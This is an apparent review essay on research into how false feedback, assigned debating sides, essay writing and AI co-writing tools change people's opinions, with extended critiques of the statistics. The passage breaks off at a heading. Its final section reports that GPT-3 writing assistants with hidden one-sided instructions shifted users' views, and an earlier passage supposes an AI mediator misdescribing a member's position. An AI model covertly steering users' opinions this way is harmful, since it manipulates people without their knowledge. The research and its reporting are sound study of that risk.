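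Even the short-term effect was weaker than in Sweden. On average people still preferred their original choice, and they ranked the faces in the opposite order only slightly more often after a swap than without one (23.8% against 14.6%), a difference that could be chance. Taya and colleagues suggest one reason for the stronger Swedish results. In the first round of ratings there, participants always rated the face in their hand first, so people who give a higher number to whatever comes first would have seemed to prefer that face. They might then have remembered that rating in the final round. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second Swedish experiment people changed their choices without having rated anything in between.

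One result from the same years suggests that a change in liking can last at least a week. As Johansson and colleagues describe it, Coppin and colleagues had people decide whether to pay for the next smell before they knew what it would be. The participants rated the smells they had paid for as more pleasant, both immediately and a week later. But they may simply have been trying to get their money's worth, and they never chose one smell over another.

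### Opinions that people have thought about

A preference for one stranger's face over another has few consequences, and a person may never think about it again. Someone's opinion on whether 16-year-olds should vote is tied to her other beliefs, such as how mature teenagers are, and she may have argued about it with friends. If a researcher reversed her answer, she might return to her old view within days because of those beliefs, perhaps faster than people return to an old preference between faces. But if she defends the reversed answer and finds that her reasons fit her other beliefs, she may have better grounds for keeping the new view than someone who defended a face she hadn't chosen.

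In the surveys by Hall and colleagues, people accepted reversed versions of their own answers on moral issues, but they may not have adopted the reversed views. Some may have assumed that they had misread the question, and others may not have cared enough to object. To find out whether their attitudes had changed, researchers would have to ask them again later, without showing them the altered answers.

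Experiments would also have to separate the effect of believing one made a choice from the effect of giving reasons for it. People who chose blind gave no reasons and came to like their supposed choices slightly more, while people whose chosen faces were swapped gave reasons and, in Sweden, changed much more. But the experiments differed in so many other ways that comparing them provides little evidence of what the reasons contributed. Strandberg's later design allows a fairer test because only some people explain their altered answers.

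The assembly member who signs an AI mediator's draft knows that she did not write it, but the mediator drew on her own paragraph, so she may regard the draft as partly hers. The card trick gave people a completely false belief about what they had chosen, and none of these experiments tested a belief that was partly true.

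## 2016 to 2020: Political attitudes a week after false feedback

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether people keep a policy opinion they wrongly believe they expressed, and whether defending it makes their attitudes change more. People's answers moved towards the false feedback within minutes, and part of the shift remained a week later. There is good evidence that the false feedback caused the shift, but weaker evidence that giving reasons enlarged it, because that finding comes from comparing people who had partly sorted themselves into groups.

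### A survey that changed its own answers

The first experiment had 140 participants, recruited on the campus of Lund University. Each rated 12 statements on a tablet by drawing a cross on a line from "completely disagree" (0) to "completely agree" (100), and marked how certain they were. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* (Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues, 2016), lists the four key statements, which proposed higher petrol taxes for city residents, subsidies for energy-efficient household appliances, national instead of local control of schools, and free after-school help with homework.

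The experimenter then returned and said that the tablet would show four of the answers at random. In fact it always showed these four, and the software had moved two of the crosses to the other side of the midpoint. A participant who had marked 80 on homework help might now see her cross at 28. The software picked the two answers at random and placed each new cross between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85, so that the answer looked like a fairly clear opinion.

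Half the participants, chosen at random, only acknowledged their answers. They endorsed each answer by reading the statement aloud, saying where their cross was, and saying whether this meant that they agreed and how strongly. The other half did the same and then justified their answers in response to a question such as "Why do you agree with that statement?" The experimenter did not argue with them. Anyone could press a button and draw a new cross, and the experimenter mentioned this to participants who hesitated.

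A few minutes later, everyone filled in a paper survey that mixed six of the old statements with six new ones. They filled in another about a week later, and the researchers told them about the altered answers only after this second survey. Hall explains in *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change* that the team submitted the first experiment for publication in 2016, but stricter standards of review required a replication. The team ran the replication in 2017, with 232 participants in the final analysis.

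### How far the answers moved

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that participants accepted | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Extra shift in altered answers, minutes later | 12.8 mm | 12.1 mm |
| Extra shift in altered answers, a week later | 4.6 mm | 7.3 mm |
| Accepted answers across the midpoint, minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| Accepted answers across the midpoint, a week later | 41% | 47% |
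| Corrected answers across the midpoint, a week later | 10% | 8% |
| Untouched answers across the midpoint, a week later | 12% | 17% |

The line was 100 mm long. The extra shift is how far all altered answers moved towards the false feedback, minus how far untouched answers moved.

More than 40% of the accepted answers were still on the wrong side of the midpoint after a week, compared with 12% and 17% of the untouched ones. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of the false feedback. Participants had been less certain of the answers they later accepted than of those they corrected (56 against 70 out of 100 in the first experiment, and 58 against 77 in the second), and they tended to be more certain of extreme answers. Someone who starts at 54 can cross the midpoint just because their mood is different, but someone who starts at 95 has to really change their mind. The accepted answers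 probably included more that started near the midpoint than the untouched answers did.

Comparing all the altered answers with all the untouched ones avoids this problem, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. With accepted and corrected answers combined, about 26% of altered answers in the first experiment were across the midpoint after a week, compared with 12% of untouched ones. In the second experiment, the figures were about 27% and 17%. The false feedback therefore led to roughly 10 to 14 extra reversals per 100 altered answers.

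In the same fair comparison, the average shift was initially about 13 mm in the first experiment and 12 mm in the second. After a week it was about 5 and 7 mm, so the effect had shrunk by nearly two thirds in the first experiment and about two fifths in the second.

These averages include people who rejected the altered answer. If the alteration did not influence them, the whole shift came from the half who accepted it. Dividing by the share who accepted then gives an effect on those people of about 9 mm after a week in the first experiment and 15 mm in the second. But the assumption is doubtful, because some people who corrected their answers also seem to have shifted.

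Strandberg and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation about transgender people moved attitudes by about 10 points out of 100. In their own study, answers had moved by 10 to 20 mm after a week when participants accepted the false feedback. The average for everyone who received false feedback is closer to 6 mm, which is still a lot for one altered cross on a tablet a week earlier.

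The change therefore seems to have lasted better for opinions on policy than for the preferences for faces that Taya and colleagues studied, which had returned to normal by the last rating. Sivén and colleagues suggest that Taya's participants may have gone back because the researchers told them about the swaps before the last ratings. As with Sharot's holiday destinations, the rating that participants gave minutes after the false feedback may also have helped the change last, but every group gave this rating, so the experiments cannot show how much it contributed.

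### Whether giving reasons added to the change

Strandberg and colleagues combined the two experiments to estimate the effect of explaining. The acceptance rates below are from Strandberg's thesis.

| | Only acknowledged | Also explained |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that participants accepted | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Shift in accepted answers, minutes later | about 20 mm | about 30 mm |
| Shift in accepted answers, a week later | about 10 mm | about 20 mm |

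Giving reasons appears to have increased the immediate change by half and doubled the change that lasted. But it also seems to have made people less willing to accept the altered answers. This difference in acceptance was not significant in the researchers' models, which also accounted for certainty and strength of opinion. But a rough calculation from the combined rates puts it at about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. If so, the people who accepted an answer after explaining it were a different selection from those who accepted one after only reading it aloud.

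Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort their results in this way, by taking account of something the treatment may have changed. Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which researchers emailed American election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. If the least friendly officials ignored the emails from Latino names, the replies to the rest of those emails would make officials seem friendlier to Latinos than they were.

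The same thing can happen with altered survey answers. Suppose explaining never makes anyone move further but makes some people notice that they disagree with the answer on the screen. Each group has 100 altered answers.

| How firmly people hold the original opinion | Number of answers | Only acknowledge | Also explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely | 45 | Accept, move 30 mm | Accept, move 30 mm |
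| Moderately | 10 | Accept, move 10 mm | Correct, do not move |
| Firmly | 45 | Correct, do not move | Correct, do not move |
| Average shift, accepted answers only | | 26.4 mm | 30 mm |
| Average shift, all answers | | 14.5 mm | 13.5 mm |

Explaining did not increase anyone's attitude change, and it slightly reduced the change overall. It appears to add 3.6 mm among accepted answers because one average excludes the ten moderate opinions and the other includes them.

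Sorting of this kind probably cannot account for the whole difference in the real data. In the group who only acknowledged the altered answers, about 55 of every 100 were accepted, and attitudes on those moved by an average of 20 mm. Suppose that explaining would have led people to correct ten of those 55, and that attitudes on those ten had not moved at all. The average for the other 45 would then have been about 24 mm, but the average for the people who explained was about 30 mm. Sorting could therefore produce at most about 4 mm of the gap, leaving about 6 mm. This limit does not hold if explaining also persuaded some people to accept answers that they would have corrected after reading them aloud.

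The safest test again uses every altered answer. The difference in movement between altered and untouched answers was 3.0 mm greater among people who explained their answers than among those who only acknowledged them in the first experiment, and 3.4 mm greater in the second. Neither result was significant on its own (p = 0.23 and p = 0.085), but both were in the same direction, and combining the two p-values gives about 0.04. Giving reasons may well have increased the change, but only by a few millimetres when averaged over everyone. The researchers chose the second experiment's size to detect the larger difference among accepted answers, so it was not designed to settle this question.

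Explaining an opinion may also unsettle it, even when nobody has tampered with it. Sivén and colleagues analysed the first experiment by counting movement in either direction. Minutes after explaining an untouched answer, people had moved about 4 mm more than those who had only read theirs out, but the difference had disappeared after a week. When Strandberg and colleagues took direction into account, explaining had no overall effect on untouched answers, presumably because movements up and down cancelled out. Explaining can therefore move answers either way for a while, and false feedback makes them move in a particular direction.

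### Longer explanations and people who changed the answer back

In the second experiment, among people who accepted the altered answer, the length of the explanation had no detectable connection with the size of the change. Longer explanations might be expected to go with more change if people persuade themselves by producing arguments. Explanations lasted between 36 and 255 seconds and averaged 93. The estimate was imprecise, so an explanation about 40 seconds longer could have gone with nearly 6 mm more change or 5 mm less.

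Length is also a crude measure of argument, since someone can give a decisive reason in ten seconds or spend two minutes repeating that schools matter. In the thesis, Strandberg takes the result to mean that committing to a position aloud may matter more than how much one says in support of it. That is possible, but counting the distinct reasons people gave and having them rate how convincing they found each one would be a better test.

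Length did matter among people who eventually corrected the answer. Those who took about 40 seconds longer ended up some 4 mm closer to the false feedback (p = 0.003). Strandberg and colleagues had noticed informally that such people often began to argue for the altered position and then backtracked. One interpretation is that starting to argue for a position shifts people's attitudes towards it, even if they then reject it.

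The recorded time included drawing a new cross, so a long time could reflect hesitation instead of argument. Someone who is unsure what she thinks will take longer to decide that the cross is wrong, and her later answers will also be less stable. The researchers did not assign people to talk for a long or a short time, so they could not separate these possibilities.

Some of the drift may already have been present in the corrections. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) had 118 people answer short, divisive statements such as "The monarchy should be abolished". When people corrected an altered answer, they put the new cross on average about 4 points nearer the middle than the original. People correct extreme answers most often, so regression to the mean would produce part of this shift without any persuasion.

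In the same study, people who corrected an answer usually did not realize that it had been altered. In 37% of corrections they said they had misread the question or the scale, in 34% they blamed the equipment, and in 29% they said they had changed their minds. Hardly anyone suspected the researchers. Many people therefore apparently believed that they had given the answer they were correcting. Believing that they had held a position a few minutes earlier is evidently not enough to make people adopt it, at least if they hold a firm opinion. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people also changed about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered, so not every correction was a response to tampering.

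### Weighing two records of the same answer

Strandberg and colleagues do not think that their participants were being irrational. A participant who fills in the paper survey has two records of what she thought a few minutes ago, her memory of the original answer and her memory of the cross she saw on the screen. She has no reason to think that the second is false. A sensible person in her position would give some weight to each:

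new answer = w × altered answer + (1 − w) × original answer

Suppose a participant's original answer was 75 and the altered one was 25. If she trusts both equally, the weight on the altered answer, w, is 0.5 and her new answer is 50. In the experiments, the original and altered answers were on average about 50 mm apart, each about 25 mm from the midpoint. When people accepted an altered answer, their own answer moved about 20 mm toward it if they had only acknowledged it (w = 0.4) and about 30 mm if they had explained it (w = 0.6). After a week, these weights had fallen to about 0.2 and 0.4. The true weights are probably a little higher, because the answers people accepted tended to start nearer the middle.

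This is a modern version of Bem's self-perception theory. Explaining a position would give people further evidence about their own attitudes, because someone who has just heard herself defend a policy has more reason to think she supports it. If what matters is having been able to give an explanation, a short one could work about as well as a long one.

The account is less able to explain how attitudes change over time. Both memories should fade during the week, but the formula doesn't specify which will fade faster. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that a person's related opinions, or her friends, family and usual news sources, may pull her back toward her original position. Both explanations are plausible, but they add influences besides the two memories. The averages could also combine people who fully adopted the new position with people who returned to the old one, with few who blended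 the two.

People may simply have repeated the answer they remembered. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted altered answers later tried to recall their original ones. For 68% of those statements, the answer they recalled had moved in the direction of the alteration. For untouched statements, only 19% of recalled answers differed from the originals at all. The Lund researchers had told participants that the paper survey would show whether people answer differently on paper and on a screen. A helpful participant might therefore have tried to reproduce her earlier answer, which would make the rating minutes later partly a test of memory. This is less likely to explain the rating a week later, when the position of a cross would have been harder to remember.

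The explanations may also have worked as public commitments. Everyone stated a position aloud to the experimenter, but those who also explained it may have felt bound by having defended it. Strandberg and colleagues accept that this could account for part of the difference between the groups. They argue more convincingly that ordinary demand effects are unlikely, because participants thought they were stating their own opinions and had no reason to suspect an experiment on persuasion. Janis and King's speakers, by contrast, knew they were arguing an assigned side.

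Cognitive dissonance looks like a poor explanation. In the thesis, Strandberg reports no sign, in hundreds of interviews, that people who accepted an altered answer felt discomfort they needed to relieve. In the study of divisive statements, people's general preference for consistency also showed no connection with whether they corrected the altered answers. This second finding is weak evidence, because the sample was small and a preference for consistency could push a person towards either the opinion she remembers or the answer she sees.

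An experiment could separate some of these accounts by telling people the truth and then asking for their opinions again. If the false record changed a person's opinion only because she took it as evidence of what she thought, learning that it was false should remove the effect. If she persuaded herself with reasons she still finds good, some of the change should remain. In both experiments, the researchers revealed the truth after the last survey, so they did not measure opinions afterward.

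### American voters and a flattering description of their views

Few people had built an identity around household appliances or school administration, the subjects of the Swedish statements. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) tried false feedback on a much more divisive question, the characters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump shortly before the 2016 presidential election.

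In the first of two experiments, the researchers approached 136 people, some outside the first televised debate and the rest in New York parks, and analysed the answers of 122. Participants compared Clinton and Trump on 12 traits, such as "trustworthy" and "experienced", by marking a line with one candidate at each end. For 69 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy of the survey with more moderate marks and stuck it over the original. The other 53 kept their own answers.

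The experimenter asked each person in the first group to explain about three of the altered answers, and they corrected only 12% of them. The experimenter then laid a transparent sheet over the survey that labelled the middle 30% of the line "open-minded", and counted the marks that fell there. Only a quarter of the group had actually put most of their marks in that range, but 97% appeared to have done so. When asked why, 94% gave reasons for being open-minded. One person who had strongly favoured Trump explained that both candidates were "in the middle".

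The second experiment, with 498 people online, took place a few days before the vote. Participants corrected 41% of the altered answers, and about 72% justified their apparent open-mindedness, with almost no difference between Clinton's and Trump's supporters. People may have found it easier to blame a website than a sheet of paper for a wrong answer. They also checked their answers silently instead of explaining them aloud. The Swedish experiments suggest that explaining makes people correct more. They are better evidence than a comparison with the first experiment, which might suggest the opposite, because participants were randomly assigned to explain or not and little else differed.

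The false feedback did not detectably change people's overall judgment of the candidates in either experiment. In New York, people whose answers had been altered rated the two candidates' competence an average of 53 points apart out of 100, compared with 48 for the others (p = 0.35), so they were, if anything, slightly more divided. The online result is weaker evidence because the main comparison used average ratings on a scale from Trump to Clinton, where shifts towards the middle by both camps would have partly cancelled out.

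So people can defend a moderate description of themselves and still prefer the same candidate just as strongly. This does not contradict the Swedish results, because the researchers never asked about the 12 traits again. Participants may have come to see Trump as slightly more diplomatic, or Clinton as slightly less so, without changing their overall view. "Open-minded" is also a compliment, and Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that people might have been less eager to explain why they were "wishy-washy".

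Other evidence on whether such changes spread is mixed. Hall and colleagues had found in Sweden that false feedback about policies influenced which side people intended to vote for, but a later study in Argentina did not find this. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. They found a large effect, of more than one standard deviation, on religious attitudes measured afterwards. This makes it less likely that the effect is confined to opinions people hardly care about.

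### Signing a text that someone else openly drafted

Anna, whose own position on giving 16-year-olds the vote is 60 but who signs a statement at 75, differs from all of these participants because she does not come to believe that she said 75 last week. She may still learn something about her own views from having signed, but she can also attribute her signature to a wish to help the group agree. A participant who sees her own cross at 28 can only suppose that she made a mistake, that the tablet recorded her answer wrongly, or that 28 is what she thinks.

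The distance is also much shorter, since the statement is only 15 points from Anna's own view. Even if she gave it the same weight after a week as people gave an altered answer they had merely acknowledged, about 0.2, she would move only 3 points, and she would probably give it less weight. An assembly of a hundred members could easily miss a change this small. The experiments give some reason to expect a larger change if the organisers also asked her to write down why she agreed, but they do not show how much of the effect of explaining depends on the false belief.

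Organisers who wanted to measure the effect of asking members for their reasons would face the selection problem again, because some members who would have signed without thinking would refuse if they had to explain themselves. The comparison would have to include those who refused.

An assembly could accidentally come closer to giving false feedback. Suppose the mediator introduces its draft with a summary of what each member wrote, and tells Tom that he supported votes at 16 "with some reservations" when he had opposed them. If he wrote his paragraph two weeks ago and does not remember it well, he may take the summary as a record of his opinion and start to explain his reservations instead of his opposition. The organisers could guard against this by showing him his original paragraph next to the summary.

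## 2022 to 2024: Debating competitions and a large failed replication

Members of an assembly know that someone else wrote the text in front of them, unlike the participants in the Swedish experiments. In that respect they are more like debaters who argue whichever side they draw, or students who write an essay for a policy they dislike. Large studies of both groups appeared between 2022 and 2024, and both groups moved towards the positions they had argued for. But the students moved just as far when the experimenter told them to write the essay without giving them a choice, which dissonance theorists had not expected.

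### A random side and fifteen minutes to prepare

Researchers can use debating competitions to test whether arguing for a position changes minds, because the organisers assign the sides at random. A politician who argues for lower taxes, by contrast, probably believed in them already. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021.

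In each debate, two teams argue for a motion and two argue against it. Debaters learn the motion and their side, prepare for 15 minutes without researching the topic, and then debate for about an hour. They answered surveys at the start of the competition and just before and after each debate.

One motion was to regret the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. To measure factual beliefs, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. If true, this would help the side in favour of the motion. To measure confidence, they asked how likely that side was to win at least half of the other debates on the motion. They excluded each debater's own debate so that answers would not depend on how good debaters thought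 they were. To measure attitudes, they had each debater divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement, with nine possible splits.

Debaters could win a cash prize for accurate answers to the first two questions:

chance of winning = 1 − (truth − stated probability)²

Here truth is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose a debater privately thinks that a statement is 60% likely to be correct. By her own estimate, she has a 76% chance of winning if she answers 60%, and a 75% chance if she exaggerates and answers 70%. An honest answer gives her the best chance of winning, but a small exaggeration lowers that chance only slightly.

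### Beliefs that moved before anyone spoke

The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the competition. The table shows how far apart their beliefs were around the debates. A positive number means debaters arguing for the motion gave answers more favourable to it than those arguing against it.

| | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
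| Confidence (0 to 100), all competitions | 5.9 | not measured |
| Confidence (0 to 100), online only | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Charity choice (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Most of the movement therefore happened during the 15 minutes of preparation. Greenwald's students had also shifted before they wrote anything, but the debaters had already put together a case in their heads. On average, they had thought of almost one more argument for their assigned side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. These percentages are uncertain because the study did not randomly vary how many arguments debaters thought of, and those who already found their side convincing may have thought of more.

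Before the debate, the gaps were 0.26 standard deviations for factual beliefs and 0.23 for confidence. These are gaps between two opposing sides, so each side had moved only about half as far. At the online competitions, the adjudicators, who did not argue for either side, judged the same factual statements. Their average was 54.6, between the two debater groups' averages of 51.5 and 60.5.

The charity choice comes closest to measuring an attitude, and it moved least. The gap before the debate could easily have been due to chance. It was larger at the competitions held in person (0.28 steps) and absent online, where the charity question was the last and most complicated one and debaters were short of time. The gap after the debate was statistically significant but only a fifth of one step. The study is therefore better evidence that arguing a side changes people's factual beliefs than that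 it changes what they want to happen.

Demand effects are a less likely explanation here than in most laboratory experiments. Everyone knew the draw was random, so debaters had no reason to think the researchers favoured their side. Only 19% guessed something like the main hypothesis, and excluding them did not reduce the effect. At the online competitions, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros and found no clear evidence that the larger prize reduced the gaps. This is a weak test, because exaggerating by 10 points would cost a debater only about 50 cents on average, even with the 50-euro prize.

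More experienced debaters showed a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 among the others, but their confidence was just as one-sided. The adjudicators predicted that the gap in factual beliefs at the online competitions would be 10.5 points, but it was 7.8. People in the debating world evidently know that arguing a side affects what debaters believe, but this knowledge has not prevented the effect.

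### An hour of hearing the other side

Schwardmann and colleagues found no significant convergence on any of the three measures, even though people had heard the same arguments for an hour. But the estimates are imprecise. The gap in factual beliefs shrank by 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of nearly 2.

Online, the average number of arguments debaters could give for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, which suggests they had been listening. The debates also seem to have reduced differences between left-wing and right-wing debaters. On the factual questions, the answers of debaters whose politics fitted the motion were 4.6 points more favourable to it before a debate and 1.4 points more favourable afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that because many debaters were arguing against their own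 political leanings, debating reinforced their assigned side but not their politics.

At the end of the online competitions' preliminary rounds, the researchers repeated the factual questions from the first survey. The gap was still about 80% of its size just after the debates (p = 0.003). Most of these debates had taken place the day before, and everyone had argued about at least one unrelated motion since. The debaters knew throughout that their sides had been assigned at random, so a position's effect on people's beliefs can last overnight even when they don't mistake it for their own. The researchers could not contact the debaters after the competitions to find out whether the effect lasted longer.

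### Thirty-nine laboratories and an essay on tuition fees

The debaters could not choose their side, and the study did not vary how free they felt to refuse it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested whether that freedom matters. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and registered their design and main analyses before collecting data. They adapted a 1983 experiment in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had 30 students write about banning alcohol on campus. In the 1983 experiment, the attitudes of students who were free to refuse and wrote against their own views moved further than those of the other groups, by a very large 2.4 standard deviations.

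In the new experiment, most students read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. Two laboratories used other unpopular proposals (harder exams and classes at 6 a.m.). The students rated the proposal from 1 to 9 straight after writing, and at nearly all the laboratories they had also rated it at least a week before the session.

Two groups learned that the committee already had enough arguments against the proposal and now needed arguments in favour. They had up to five minutes to type three short paragraphs. In the high-choice group, the experimenter first reminded each student that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and gave them a consent form to sign. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told each student to begin. A third group was as free to refuse as the high-choice group but wrote a neutral essay suggesting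 other topics for future committees.

| | High choice, essay in favour | Low choice, essay in favour | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the proposal, first rating | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the proposal, after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. The high-choice group changed by 0.02 standard deviations more than the low-choice group, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Earlier meta-analyses had put the average effect in such experiments at 0.5 or 0.8. Writing in favour of the proposal did have an effect, as the high-choice group changed by 0.31 standard deviations more than the group that wrote a neutral essay, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.41. Comparing only the ratings after writing gives similar differences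 of −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) and 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34).

Ratings rose by one point among students who wrote in favour and by nearly half a point among students who wrote about something else. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the rise in this neutral group, since the first ratings were close to the bottom of the scale. The neutral group had also just read that the university was considering the proposal, which may have led some of them to think about it again. Arguing for the proposal therefore raised ratings by about half a point on a nine-point scale, and most students remained firmly against it.

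Researchers in this field have usually excluded students who refused to write or who argued for the wrong side. Vaidis and colleagues kept these students in the main analysis to avoid bias from selective refusal. When they excluded them as a check, they removed 11% of the high-choice group and 6% of the low-choice group, and the difference between the groups' final ratings went from −0.06 to +0.03 points. Both figures are close to zero, but the exclusions moved the result in the direction that dissonance theory predicts. The same selection could bias the result more in a small experiment with more exclusions.

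### What remains of each explanation

The result is a serious problem for versions of dissonance theory that require people to feel responsible for what they have done. Festinger's original theory requires only inconsistency, so it is easier to reconcile with the result. Students who wrote in favour of the proposal reported feeling more conflicted than the neutral group (about 2.6 versus 1.9 on a five-point scale) and slightly more uncomfortable.

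It is less clear whether these feelings changed anyone's mind. Among high-choice students who wrote in favour of the proposal, those who felt more conflicted rated it less favourably, which is the opposite of what one might expect if conflict drives attitude change. But the students reported their feelings after rating the proposal, so those who had already changed their minds may have remembered the task as less unpleasant.

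Vaidis and colleagues count the discomfort as evidence against Bem's self-perception theory, which involves no inner conflict. This seems premature, because a student can feel uncomfortable while writing an essay and still infer his opinion from having written it. The lack of an effect of choice is stronger evidence against the theory, since a student should infer less about his opinion from an essay the experimenter told him to write than from one he chose to write.

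Self-persuasion fits both findings. A student who has thought of three good reasons to raise fees can find them convincing whether or not he was free to refuse, and Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this explanation. But they did not separate self-persuasion from the effect of simply thinking about the proposal for several minutes, because the neutral group was thinking about other matters.

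A demand effect could also produce this pattern, because asking students for arguments in favour gives them the same hint about what the researchers want in both choice conditions. Vaidis and colleagues excluded the roughly 400 students who seemed to have worked out the study's purpose. In other tasks, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged less than half the effect of the essay, so guessing the hypothesis probably explains only part of it. Students might still have wanted to appear consistent. The experiment ended with the session, so there were no later ratings to test this or show whether the change lasted.

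If the result extends to assemblies, reminding Tom that he need not sign will do little to keep his opinion from changing, although it still makes his signature better evidence of what he thinks. Asking him to write arguments for votes at 16 could shift his opinion a little. The experiment does not show what signing alone would do, because no group endorsed the proposal without writing about it.

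### Did the low-choice students feel free anyway?

Several psychologists published objections, which members of the replication team answered in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). In the most important objection, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice students rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale, higher than in most earlier experiments. If these students also felt responsible for their essays, both groups would have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes equally.

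Sleegers and colleagues replied that in nine earlier studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. They also noted that theorists have never agreed on how much freedom dissonance requires. If dissonance increases gradually with freedom, a two-point gap between the groups should have produced at least a small difference in attitudes. The objection is stronger if there is a threshold and most of the low-choice students were above it. That is possible, but their answers varied widely around the average of 4.44, so many of them must have felt they had little choice.

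Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling instead of the student's assigned group. Among those who wrote in favour of the proposal, only students who reported high freedom moved towards it.

Sleegers and colleagues point out that a third factor could produce this pattern, even though it looks like the missing dissonance effect. Suppose half the students are firmly against higher fees, feel pushed into writing the essay, and do not change their minds. The other half are only mildly against, feel free, and move by two points. Felt freedom will then correlate with attitude change even if making someone feel freer has no effect on their attitude. The students also answered the question about freedom after rating the proposal, so those who had become more favourable to it might have remembered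 the essay as more voluntary.

The random assignment provides a cleaner test. It raised felt freedom by about two points on average, without a corresponding change in attitudes. A defender of the theory could answer that the reminder changed what students said about their freedom more than what they felt. To settle this, researchers would need a low-choice condition in which students feel they cannot refuse, which modern ethical rules make difficult.

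### The topic, the pandemic and the old experiments

The choice of topic raises another doubt. Before the experiment, Vaidis and colleagues tested 15 possible proposals on students at some of the universities. The students found a rise in tuition fees suitably unpopular and important, but they often considered the proposals unlikely to happen. A student who thinks the university will never raise its fees has little reason to feel responsible for helping to raise them, which could weaken dissonance in the versions of the theory that require foreseeable harm. This would not restore confidence in the older evidence, however, because earlier researchers who reported large effects had often used tuition fees too.

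Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic, much as Zanna and Cooper's participants blamed a pill. Sleegers and colleagues replied that blaming the pandemic should also have removed the effect of writing the essay. But that follows only if dissonance caused the essay effect. If the students had persuaded themselves with their own arguments, blaming the pandemic for their discomfort would not have changed the effect.

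Other objections were that the essays were short, with at most three arguments, and that students first did an unrelated task, which might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the earlier task should have affected both choice groups equally. This does not quite answer the objection, because anything that weakens dissonance in both groups also shrinks the difference between them. They also argue, more convincingly, that if a brief task beforehand is enough to remove the effect, the effect can hardly matter much in daily life, where people are nearly always busy with other things.

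Sleegers and colleagues argue that the older essay experiments were too small to be reliable. The 104 studies they collected, all of which had manipulated choice, averaged about 17 participants per condition, and none had preregistered analyses. A study needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, a typical size in social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. If journals mostly published the experiments that worked, a few chance successes could have looked like a well-established effect. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one of the methods that support it.

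Freedom to refuse might still matter more in some cultures than in others. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes reanalysing the data from 18 countries. The researchers expect stronger effects in individualistic countries and among people who see themselves as more independent of others, but have not yet reported results. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant variation between laboratories (p = 0.07), which leaves room for modest differences. But the average effect of choice was almost zero, so a sizeable effect in many of the countries would have to be offset by an opposite effect in others.

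## 2023 to 2026: Writing with an AI that suggests one side

The students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees knew which side they were arguing. People who write with an autocomplete tool are free to give their own opinion, but if most of the tool's suggestions favour one side, they may end up arguing for it without having decided to.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began this line of research in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When writers paused, a suggestion appeared in grey, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant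 said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

The researchers did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might commit people to it. They asked afterwards what people had thought before the task, but the assistants had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Bem and McConnell's students had misremembered their earlier opinions in a similar way.

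### Two experiments with biased autocomplete

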